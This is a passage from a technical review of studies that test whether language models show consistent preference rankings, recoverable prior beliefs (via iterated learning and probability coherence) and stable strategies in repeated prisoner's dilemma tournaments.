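Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models. They asked the models which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people in the path of a runaway car should be sacrificed, which of two American cities is larger, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings, labelled the options with random letters, and sampled several answers each time at the model's default temperature.

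Their null model is a single ranking with the same noise, of any shape, for every pair. They gave each item a score equal to its average win rate, and fitted the rising curve that best predicts a pair's win rate from the gap between the two scores. They simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve. For both the real and simulated data, they measured how far P_xz falls short of strong stochastic transitivity, averaged over all sets of three items, and compared the results. In the 90-90-60 example, the shortfall is 30 percentage points.

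The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one for all 28 combinations of model and task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The excess also appeared when the researchers tested each of the eight combinations of wording and order separately, so it isn't just a result of pooling different prompts. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, which is statistically significant but negligible, to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas.

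The control for labels is weaker. According to the published algorithm, the researchers drew two letters for each pair and kept them for all of that pair's comparisons. If a model favours some letters over others, that bias would shift the rates of some pairs but not others, which is the kind of irregularity the test detects. Fixing the wording and the order would not remove the bias. Chawla and colleagues say the test could be repeated with fixed labels, but they focused on wording and order.

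### Fitting several rankings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture. Its building block is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into win rates, in which i beats j with probability e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j). They added a probability α that the model simply flips a coin, and allowed up to five sets of scores, called components:

P_ij = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) e^θ_ik / (e^θ_ik + e^θ_jk)]

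where π_k is the share of choices that come from component k. They summarise the shares as an effective number of components, exp(−Σ_k π_k ln π_k). Two equal components give 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.4.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
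| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

\* The fitting procedure did not settle on a reliable answer.

In nine of the 28 cases the effective number is about 1, although the earlier test rejected a single noisy ranking in all 28. Both results can be right, because some violations are real but too small to justify a second ranking, as with Qwen 3.6 on city populations. That can't explain OLMo 3 on half-lives, which has one component but an excess shortfall of 7.7 points, among the five largest. Its choices may resemble the 90-90-60 example, which no mixture can reproduce, so adding rankings would not help. Running the triangle test on the same data would show how many of the violations a mixture could explain.

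The counts are rough. To check the method, Chawla and colleagues generated artificial data from a known number of rankings and tried to recover them. They describe the results as reliable for up to four rankings, but the simulations they report used one, two, three or five. Recovery was poor when there were many similar rankings or when most choices were coin flips. Values of 4.86 and 4.89 are also so close to the limit of five that the true number could be higher.

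Predicting held-out choices is a better test of the mixture. The researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture to the rest, and predicted the missing win rates. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. It gained little or nothing on jokes and city populations, even though most models have more than one component there. Extra components evidently don't always capture patterns that carry over to new pairs.

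A component that predicts well may still not be one of several rankings that the model picks between at random. Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to all wordings and both orders together, and half of the joke prompts told the model that it was a professional comedian. If a model ranked jokes one way as a comedian and another way otherwise, the pooled data would show two equal components, even though each prompt had only one ranking. GPT-OSS's value of 2.00 for jokes is consistent with such an even split, though other explanations are possible. Fitting the mixture separately for each prompt would show whether the split comes from the prompts.

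On the car dilemmas, some components look like moral outlooks. The choices in Gemma 4's single component protect children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. This component resembles the largest one in data from human volunteers, which accounts for 59% of choices. In a smaller human component (26%), the choices protect doctors and executives instead. A mixture is expected in the human data because they come from many people.

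Choices about city populations are harder to interpret as several stable preferences. DeepSeek-R1 ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two components, which together make up 41% of its choices, but 41st in the largest component. Denver is actually the 19th largest US city. Population is a matter of fact, so these rankings don't suggest two sets of values, and Chawla and colleagues call the pattern "structured confusion". The same statistical pattern on the car dilemmas could therefore reflect confusion about particular characters as easily as several moral views.

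### Seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found little support for mixtures of several stable preferences. They tested five widely used models on seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty, sanctity and physical care. Each model had to pick the worse of two one-sentence violations, each of a different principle. In one pair, a professor gives a student a bad grade out of dislike, and a boy sets traps to kill stray cats. The researchers grouped the violations into six blocks by severity, with 21 pairs in each. Six blocks, two presentation orders and five models made 60 choice sets.

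The researchers switched reasoning off and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first word of the answer, instead of repeating each question. These probabilities are the choice rates themselves, so a cycle can't come from too few runs.

They applied three tests to each set. The weak-order test requires the model to favour the higher-ranked violation at least 50% of the time in every pair, and the firm-order test requires at least 90%. For the mixture test, a program tried to reproduce the 21 rates by assigning weights to all 5,040 rankings of the seven principles.

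| Model | Weak order (of 12) | Firm order (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) | Same result in both presentation orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The choices were far from random. 60% of sets followed a weak order, but only 0.24% would have if a coin flip had decided the majority in each pair.

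The detailed results count against the idea that several rankings explain the cycles. None of the 24 sets with a majority cycle fitted a mixture, so none of those cycles can have arisen the way the adviser's did. All 13 sets that did fit a mixture also followed a weak order.

The mixture test is very strict because the rates are exact, so any violation beyond rounding error counts as a failure. A model that picks x over y and y over z 99% of the time, and x over z 97% of the time, would fail by one percentage point. GPT-5.2 failed on some sets even though it followed the same ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair. So although only 22% of sets passed, the other 78% were not necessarily chaotic.

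Reversing the presentation order is more revealing. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, showing the same pairs the other way round changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity. Of the four that stayed the same, two had the same ranking both times, both from GPT-5.2, and the other two had the same cycle both times. This count treats a swap of two neighbouring principles as a change, and some of the 26 changes were no bigger than that. Others turned the ranking almost upside down. In the fifth block, Gemini's order went from

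physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty

to

loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care.

A preference for one position could produce such a reversal. If all the pairs come from one fixed list, a model that always picks the situation shown first will seem to have a perfectly consistent ranking that matches the order of the list. Reversing every pair then reverses the ranking. A set of choices can therefore pass the test for a single order even if the moral content didn't influence them.

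### A hierarchy made by averaging

Researchers often average a model's answers over several versions of a question before they look for a ranking. This can produce a ranking that doesn't match the model's answers to any single version, as in this invented example.

| | P_xy | P_yz | P_xz | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% | Cycle |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% | Opposite cycle |
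| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% | Order xyz |

Neither set fits a single order or a mixture, but their average fits both. When two sets each fit a mixture, their average must fit one too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak-order test and the mixture test. Gemini passed the mixture test despite failing it in all 12 individual sets. In the averaged data, all four models ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, as most people had in an earlier study. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that these models share a stable, fairly human-like moral hierarchy.

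The abstract's claim that the averaged structure matched no individual choice set is slightly too strong. It holds for three of the four models, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is exactly the one it gave in the fourth block, in both presentation orders. The averaged hierarchy may also reflect how the models responded to severity rather than to the principles, because human raters had judged the physical-care violations to be more severe than the loyalty violations in every block.

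Averaging may also help to explain why models look more consistent in studies of gambling. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 open models pairs of gambles with different prizes and chances of winning, and averaged the two presentation orders before testing. Of 30 conditions per model, an average of 25 fitted a mixture of stable preferences at the lowest temperature and 28 at the highest. High temperature pushes every choice rate towards 50%, and rates of 50% always fit a mixture, so the rise doesn't mean that preferences became clearer. The gambles also came in sets of five, and a mixture is easier to fit to five gambles than to seven principles.

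An earlier study by the same group, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), sampled choices from ten Llama models and pooled them over both orders. It found substantial evidence against transitivity in only 11 of 600 tests, and the mixture usually described the choices best.

### Why the two moral studies disagree

Chawla and colleagues conclude that models contain several rankings, while Wasson and colleagues find little evidence of them. Much of this disagreement comes from their use of different tests. Chawla and colleagues test whether several rankings predict choices better than one, and Wasson and colleagues test whether any mixture of rankings reproduces the choice rates exactly. A mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without reproducing the rates exactly.

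The two studies also define "one ranking" differently. The weak-order test allows each pair its own error rate, up to 50%, so it accepts the 90-90-60 rates that Chawla and colleagues' null model rules out. Because that null model is a special case of a mixture, the 47 choice sets in which Wasson and colleagues found no mixture can't come from one ranking with uniform noise either. The studies agree on this point, although they tested different models in different ways.

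Another difference is reasoning. As in the loan example, different reasoning texts can lead to different choices, and each line of reasoning could follow its own ranking. Sampling finished answers would pick up this mixture of rankings, which can't be seen by reading only the first word with reasoning switched off. Reasoning might also make choices more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites experiments by Tak and colleagues in which models widely violated transitivity and related axioms, but did so substantially less when they used more reasoning tokens.

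Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 answers directly and was also assigned several components in all four of Chawla and colleagues' tasks. The obvious next experiment is to give the same models the same pairs with reasoning on and off, then apply both sets of tests.

A single fixed rule can also produce cycles, without noise or multiple rankings. Suppose someone chooses by prize when two gambles have similar chances of winning, and by chance when the difference is large. If each gamble in a series has a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance than the one before, this person will prefer each gamble to the next but the last to the first. Song and colleagues found 330 cycles among sets of three gambles, and 222 of them went in the direction this rule predicts. Qwen 3 30B accounted for 54 of the 222, and five models showed the opposite tendency, so the rule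 describes some models much better than others. Chawla and colleagues mention this kind of explanation, and also noise correlated across items, which their data can't separate from a mixture.

A more basic obstacle is that choice rates alone don't identify the rankings behind them. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) shows this with two invented data sets, each with 100 rounds of three comparisons. In the first, every round follows a consistent ranking, with the adviser's three rankings in almost equal shares. In the second, every round is a cycle, with 66 in one direction and 34 in the reverse. The choice rates are nearly the same (66%, 67% and 33% against 66%, 66% and 34%), and both sets satisfy the triangle inequality. Distinguishing them requires a record of which answers came from the same round.

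Birnbaum also doubted the mixture test's assumption that people's repeated choices are independent. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered that his tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and that their results do not replicate within participants. Fresh runs of a language model largely avoid this dispute because one run cannot affect another, but they do not solve the identification problem. Both 2026 studies of moral choices made every comparison in a separate request, so they have no rounds to examine.

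Asking for all three comparisons in one conversation would create rounds, but it may also change the choices. When Song and colleagues showed 12 models their ten most recent choices before each new one, the average number of conditions that fitted a mixture fell from 26 to 17 out of 30, and the average number that followed a weak order fell from 23 to 11. Question order also affected the results for one Llama 2 model: the number of conditions that fitted a mixture ranged from 0 to 30 across ten random orders of the same comparisons.

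## Can repeated judgements reveal a model's prior assumptions?

Two models can read the same loan application and give different chances of repayment because they started with different expectations about borrowers. A prior is what a model expects before it sees any evidence. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner combines a prior with evidence. If h is a hypothesis, such as "this coin lands heads 70% of the time", and d is the evidence, then

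p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Here p(h) is the prior, and p(d | h) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, p(h | d), is the posterior, or the revised probability of the hypothesis.

After seven heads in ten tosses, someone with no expectations about the coin should estimate the chance of heads at about 67%, while someone nearly sure the coin was fair should stay close to 50%. Both saw the same tosses, so the difference comes from their priors. In principle, a record of a model's estimates could reveal its prior.

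### Why not just ask?

*LLM-Prior* (2025) asked a model to turn short descriptions of a coin into priors for its probability of heads. The priors took the form Beta(a, b), which has an average of a/(a + b) and expresses more confidence when a and b are larger. When the prompt expressed a fairly confident belief that the coin was fair, the model returned Beta(5, 5). For a coin described as biased towards heads, it returned Beta(18, 2), which has an average of 90%. This is useful for turning an expert's words into numbers, but the model was only restating the prompt, so its answers don't show the model's own assumptions about coins.

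Psychologists have a similar problem with people. *PriorProbe* (2026) notes that the probabilities people state are often incoherent and subject to reporting biases. A person or a model may also state one expectation and use another when judging a real case.

### A chain of estimates

Iterated learning infers a model's prior from its judgements. Psychologists had used the method with people for years before *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4.

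In one task, the prompt gives the age of a randomly chosen man, say 40, and asks what age he will live to. Suppose the model answers 82. A computer then picks a random age between 1 and 82, say 17, and asks the same question about a man aged 17 in a fresh run, so the model can't see its earlier answers. If the model now answers 76, the next age it is given as evidence is picked from between 1 and 76.

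Suppose the current estimates in many parallel chains follow the prior. The computer draws new evidence for each chain from p(d | h), so each combination of hypothesis and evidence occurs as often as the model's probabilities imply. If the model then draws each new estimate at random from its posterior, those frequencies stay the same, so the estimates still follow the prior. Under fairly general conditions, the chains reach this state from any starting point, which is why their estimates should reveal the prior. This procedure is called Gibbs sampling.

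The argument works only if each answer is a random draw from the posterior rather than the model's best guess. The way the computer generates evidence must also match the model's assumptions about how evidence arises. *PriorProbe* warns that a mismatch can bias the result.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each task, at temperature 1. For lifespans, film takings, cake baking times and three other everyday quantities, GPT-4's most common values matched those from earlier experiments with people. The shapes of the distributions sometimes differed. For the reigns of pharaohs, GPT-4 was more accurate than people, who tend to overestimate their length. The researchers made all these comparisons by eye because the human data were available only as published charts.

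In a stricter check, the researchers used the recovered prior to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off. For proteins that turn a gene on, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. For proteins that turn a gene off, the correlation was 0.79 compared with 0.72, but the typical error was slightly larger (0.27 compared with 0.26). The recovered prior was therefore barely better than the flat one at predicting GPT-4's answers.

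They also applied the method to events that models are often reluctant to predict. They gave the model a year for the arrival of human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow. For the next prompt, the computer picked a new year for human-level AI between 2024 and the model's answer. The chains settled on a median of 2042 for superhuman AI, and similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

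These dates may reflect the procedure more than GPT-4's expectations. If a model had no view about dates and always added ten years to the year in the prompt, its answers would settle at a median of about 2043.

### How a chain can produce a false prior

The coin task gave the strangest result. The prompt reported the number of heads in ten tosses and asked the model to estimate the number in another 100. The computer then tossed a simulated coin ten times, using that estimate as the chance of heads. After 12 steps, most of GPT-4's estimates were close to 0% or 100%. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4's prior assumption is that most coins land the same way nearly every time.

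Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, showed that a model with no such belief would produce the same picture. Suppose it simply repeats the observed proportion, so that three heads in ten always gives an estimate of 30 in 100. If x_t is the number of heads at step t, the next number comes from ten tosses of a coin with a chance x_t/10 of heads:

x_(t+1) ~ Binomial(10, x_t/10)

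After a round with three heads, the next three rounds of ten tosses might give four, six and then five. The count keeps varying until it reaches 0 or 10, then stays there because the coin can now land on only one side.

The average result of each step equals the number before it:

E[x_(t+1)] = 10 × E[x_t]/10 = E[x_t]

So the average over many chains never changes. In the end every chain is at 0 or 10, which makes the average 10 times the chance of finishing at all heads. Therefore

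P(all heads) = x_0/10

A chain that starts from three heads ends at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70% of the time. If it starts from five heads, each ending has a 50% chance. The final distribution depends only on the starting point and the repeating rule, even though it looks like a prior.

Twelve steps are enough to create the illusion, since roughly 60% of chains starting from five heads would have reached one end by then. The rule may also explain why Zhu and Griffiths list the coin chains as having converged after a single step, although the chains' estimates kept spreading towards the ends. In the gene task, they checked convergence with a test that mainly detects changes in the typical value. If they used it for the coin too, it could easily have missed this spread, because the average stays the same under the repeating rule.

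### Changing the starting point

The starting point eventually stops affecting the results of Gibbs sampling, but it continues to affect those of the repeating rule. Cui and Yu therefore started coin chains from every number of heads between 0 and 10 and compared the final distributions. They tested six models released in 2024, all at temperature 1.

| Model | Where the coin chains settled | Did the start matter? |
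|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Nearly always all heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mostly all tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A bell shape around 50% heads | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | A bell shape around 50% heads | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low shares of heads | No |

GPT-4o mini closely followed the formula for the repeating rule, so its chains provide no evidence about a prior. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, which let its chains escape from all tails but not from all heads, while Gemma did the reverse. Cui and Yu attribute GPT-4o's result to the procedure rather than to a belief that coins always land heads.

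In the lifespan task, every model settled on similar distributions whatever the starting point, so Cui and Yu conclude that the models were sampling in this task. They tested only these two tasks because of the cost, but argue that the test applies to any task because the results of true Gibbs sampling always eventually stop depending on a reasonable starting point.

A chain can't be Gibbs sampling if its long-run distribution depends on where it started, but a chain without that dependence may not be Gibbs sampling either. Suppose a model has a flat prior and always reports its best estimate, (heads + 1)/12, with no randomness. Its chains settle into a hump around 50% wherever they start, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The flat prior has no hump, and its standard deviation is 29 points. The two Claude models' bell shapes could have arisen this way.

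Cui and Yu acknowledge that a deterministic rule might pass their test, but say that in practice this usually indicates some prior. The rule in this example does contain a prior, but the chain gives the wrong shape for it. The lifespan results have the same weakness, because a model that answered "78" every time would pass with a "prior" consisting of a single age.

A more direct check is to send the same prompt many times. After three heads in ten tosses, draws from the posterior under a flat prior would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so a model that always answers 30% is not drawing from that posterior.

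The six models did not include GPT-4, which the original study used. GPT-4's chains began from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, so separating the original results by starting point would help settle which explanation fits. There seems to be no iterated-learning study of a model released in 2025 or 2026.

### Questions with no evidence

Another way to look for a prior is to ask questions that contain no useful evidence. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked how far each string had been shifted along the alphabet to encode a message. No answer was better than any other, but Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one small shift. The researchers suggest this reflects the Caesar cipher, which shifts letters by three. A general bias towards small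 numbers could have a similar effect.

Their method has no chains and doesn't assume that the model follows Bayes' rule. It uses the probabilities of the possible answers, which takes more than black-box access. For each prompt i, let y_i be the logarithms of the answers' probabilities relative to one reference answer. The method assumes

y_i = u + δ_i + noise

where u is the shared prior on this scale and δ_i is the evidence in the prompt. In all their experiments with language models, Cheng and colleagues set the evidence to zero. The estimate of u is then just the average of y_i, pulled slightly towards zero, so "prior" here is another name for the model's average preference between answers.

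This average can still be informative. The researchers also used questions about social groups where the right answer is that there isn't enough information. Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for disability and religion, but these came from quite different patterns of answers. For disability, it rarely chose "unknown" and divided its probability between the stereotyped and the opposite answer. For religion, it mostly chose "unknown", and the bias came from the small remainder.

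### Repeated estimates of one event

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of a prior in models' probability judgements. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to estimate probabilities for 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. For each pair, they used separate prompts for the single events and for combinations such as "rainy and cold" and "rainy or cold".

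Probability theory links these answers. For example,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

If a model gives 50% for rain, 20% for cold without rain, and 60% for rain or cold, its estimates are inconsistent, because the first two should add up to the third but exceed it by 10 percentage points. Equations that probabilities must satisfy, like this one, are called probability identities. Testing a model against them, like measuring agreement rates, requires no answer key.

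The violations followed a pattern also seen in people. Identities with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero on average. Those with one extra added term came out positive, and those with two came out larger still. A model that answered 50% to everything would show this pattern in an extreme form, which suggests that something pulls the estimates towards 50%. Larger models had smaller violations, but none was fully coherent.

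The researchers also sent each prompt five times at temperature 1 and calculated the mean and variance of the answers. The variance was low when the mean was near 0% or 100%, and highest in between, as it is in people.

### The Bayesian Sampler

To explain both patterns, Zhu and Griffiths turned to a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. It supposes that a person imagines N cases, counts the number x in which the event happens, and combines the count with a Beta(β, β) prior, which is centred on 50%:

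judgement = (x + β)/(N + 2β)

If θ is the underlying probability of the event, repeated judgements have

mean = (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)²

With ten imagined cases and β = 1, the predictions are as follows.

| Underlying probability | Average judgement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% | 0 points |
| 10% | 16.7% | 7.9 points |
| 50% | 50% | 13.2 points |
| 90% | 83.3% | 7.9 points |
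| 100% | 91.7% | 0 points |

The prior adds β/(N + 2β), here 8.3 points, to every judgement. These additions cancel in an identity with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms. Each added term beyond that balance leaves 8.3 points uncancelled, which reproduces the pattern of violations.

But those averages can arise without a prior. In a rival theory, the person counts imagined cases but misreads some at random. If the chance of misreading each case is one in twelve, the average judgements are exactly those in the table. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't distinguish between the two theories.

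An even simpler explanation for the variance is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the maximum possible spread depends on the mean. Answers that average 2% can't have a standard deviation above 14 percentage points, whereas answers that average 50% can have one of up to 50 points.

It would matter little for answers that vary by only a few points, but random disturbances on the log-odds scale, ln[p/(1 − p)], have the same effect further from the ends. A disturbance that moves 50% to 60% would move 90% only to 93%, and 98% to 98.7%. Such disturbances produce the same rise and fall without imagined cases or a prior, so the shape of the curve is very weak evidence for the Bayesian Sampler.

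The theory makes a sharper prediction because the same two numbers, N and β, determine both the violations and the curve, a link that a bounded scale does not imply. If identities with one extra term are off by 8.3 points on average, the variance should fall to zero at average judgements of 8.3% and 91.7%, and no average should lie outside that range.

Zhu and Griffiths don't report this comparison. They found that larger models had smaller violations, and that their curves were lower and reached further towards the ends. That fits the theory, but larger models could simply be less noisy and better informed. Five repeats are also too few to measure the curve precisely. For roughly bell-shaped answers, each variance estimate would have a standard error of about 70% of the true variance.

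Their preference for the Bayesian Sampler rests mainly on a theoretical argument that predicting the next word amounts to implicit Bayesian inference. The argument assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter, and they admit this may not strictly hold for words. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites later experiments that count against the argument. If a Bayesian model extends a series of coin tosses with its own predictions, its estimate can change in any one continuation but should stay the same on average across continuations. In controlled tests, language models' estimates did not stay the same on average.

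The two 2024 studies also rest on different assumptions. In the Bayesian Sampler, each judgement is the average of a posterior, while iterated learning requires each judgement to be a random draw from one. If the Bayesian Sampler describes a model correctly, iterated learning will generally get that model's prior wrong.

### Newer models

No study seems to have repeated the mean and variance test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Several have tested whether models follow the probability rules, and the newest models usually break them less often or by smaller amounts.

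Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared judgements by OpenAI's GPT-5 with a large set of human judgements. One test covered the conjunction rule, by which "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone. Overall, GPT-5 violated the rule 18.8% of the time and people violated it 58.5% of the time, according to Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 100%. Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's remaining errors don't come from noise. The Bayesian Sampler could accommodate the near-perfect sums with a large N and a weak prior, so results of this kind can't easily refute it.

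A model that follows one coherence rule may still break another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral broke the conjunction rule in 0 to 10% of cases. Their estimates should also have moved steadily in one direction as a stated dose increased, but they went the wrong way in 28 to 33% of cases.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separates changes due to wording from incoherence that persists across wordings. Its results are difficult to explain by one common prior. Seven current models estimated the probability of an event, such as a factory closing. In separate runs, they estimated the probability that a news source was careful, and the probability of the event if the source was careful and if it wasn't. Together, these separate estimates imply a probability for the event. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and implied probabilities differed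 by less than 2 percentage points on average. Incoherence clearly persisted across three wordings in four of the seven models, though it was very small in GPT-6.1 Sol.

Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than the implied ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. Both differences were small compared with the variation between questions. If every model pulled its estimates towards the middle, we would instead expect their errors on the same questions to be in the same direction.

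Judgements also become more coherent when a model can see its other answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), models estimated related probabilities about future events. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, most sets of answers broke a rule of probability. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4. Even a one-point mismatch can break a rule, so these counts don't show how large the errors were. Jhang measured the size of the errors for conjunctions. Asking separately raised the estimate for "A and B", relative to the estimate for the less likely event alone, by only 2.3 to 3.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

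Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models follow Bayes' rule, using an invented world of proteins where the exact posterior was known. Without reasoning, models updated badly, but with reasoning they were nearly exact on the simpler version of the task. Accurate updating isn't enough for iterated learning, which needs a random draw from the posterior. A model that calculates the posterior and then has to give one number will probably report the average or the most likely value instead.

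The answers of newer models may also vary too little to reveal much. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) collected judgements of 210 everyday inferences from eight reasoning models and from 25 to 30 people per item. The models' repeated answers almost never varied as much as the people's. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because the human answers came from many people. Repeating the mean and variance test on such models would require about 50 runs per event to estimate each variance with a standard error of 20%.

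## Do models show recurring strategies in games and sequential tasks?

Besides prior assumptions, a model may have a strategy, a rule for reacting to what has already happened. Repeated games are a convenient place to look for one because researchers can observe what the model does when its choices affect a score, rather than relying on how it describes itself in a personality questionnaire.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

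In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

Repetition changes the incentives because a player can punish a defection later. Suppose the match continues after each round with probability δ, and the opponent cooperates until the first defection and never again. Always cooperating then earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average, and always defecting earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

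3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2

So cooperation can pay if the match has at most a 50% chance of ending after each round.

Four numbers summarise how a player reacts to the last round. Each is the chance that the player cooperates after one of the four possible outcomes. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect, and the first letter in each pair is the player's own move.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
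|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat: copy the opponent's last move | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger: never cooperate again after a defection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: repeat a move that earned 3 or 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternate whatever happens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The summary ignores the first move and everything before the last round.

### Tournaments between models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) seem to have been the first to apply these fingerprints to language models on a large scale. They ran seven tournaments, in which small models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Each tournament had five phases, and players with higher scores had more copies in the next. Every model got the same prompt, which listed the payoffs, the chance of the match ending and the moves so far.

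In six tournaments, models from OpenAI and Google played mainly against ten fixed strategies. In the seventh, models from three providers played against one another, against a player that moved at random, and against a program that used Bayes' rule to guess its opponent's strategy. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round.

| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
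| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) | .996 | .473 | .323 | .163 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku) | .987 | .626 | .647 | .397 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | .992 | .091 | .159 | .151 |

The three models behaved almost identically after mutual cooperation. They differed after an opponent had exploited them (the CD column), when Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. These figures come from a small share of the moves, because all three models cooperated more than 92% of the time overall. The published table gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and each tournament ran only once.

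### The model, the prompt or the opponents?

If a fingerprint is a property of the model, it should reappear in other tournaments. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played in five tournaments, and the table shows how often each cooperated after an opponent had exploited it.

| Opponents at the start | Chance of ending | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fixed strategies | 10% | .155 | .034 |
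| Mostly fixed strategies | 25% | .185 | .017 |
| Mostly fixed strategies | 75% | .167 | .000 |
| Mostly fixed strategies, random player restored each phase | 10% | .234 | .110 |
| Mostly language models | 10% | .473 | .091 |

GPT-4o mini's rate tripled, from .155 to .473, when its opponents changed and the chance of the game ending stayed at 10%. It could have used the same strategy against both sets of opponents. For example, a player might cooperate 60% of the time after an opponent's first defection, but only 5% of the time after later ones. If a quarter of the defections it meets are first ones, it cooperates after 19% of all defections, and if three quarters are, it cooperates after 46%. Isolated defections are presumably more common among mostly cooperative models, so a fixed rule of this kind could produce much of the increase.

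The two models ranked in the same order in all five tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros call the fingerprints persistent, which is fair for this ranking but not for the numbers.

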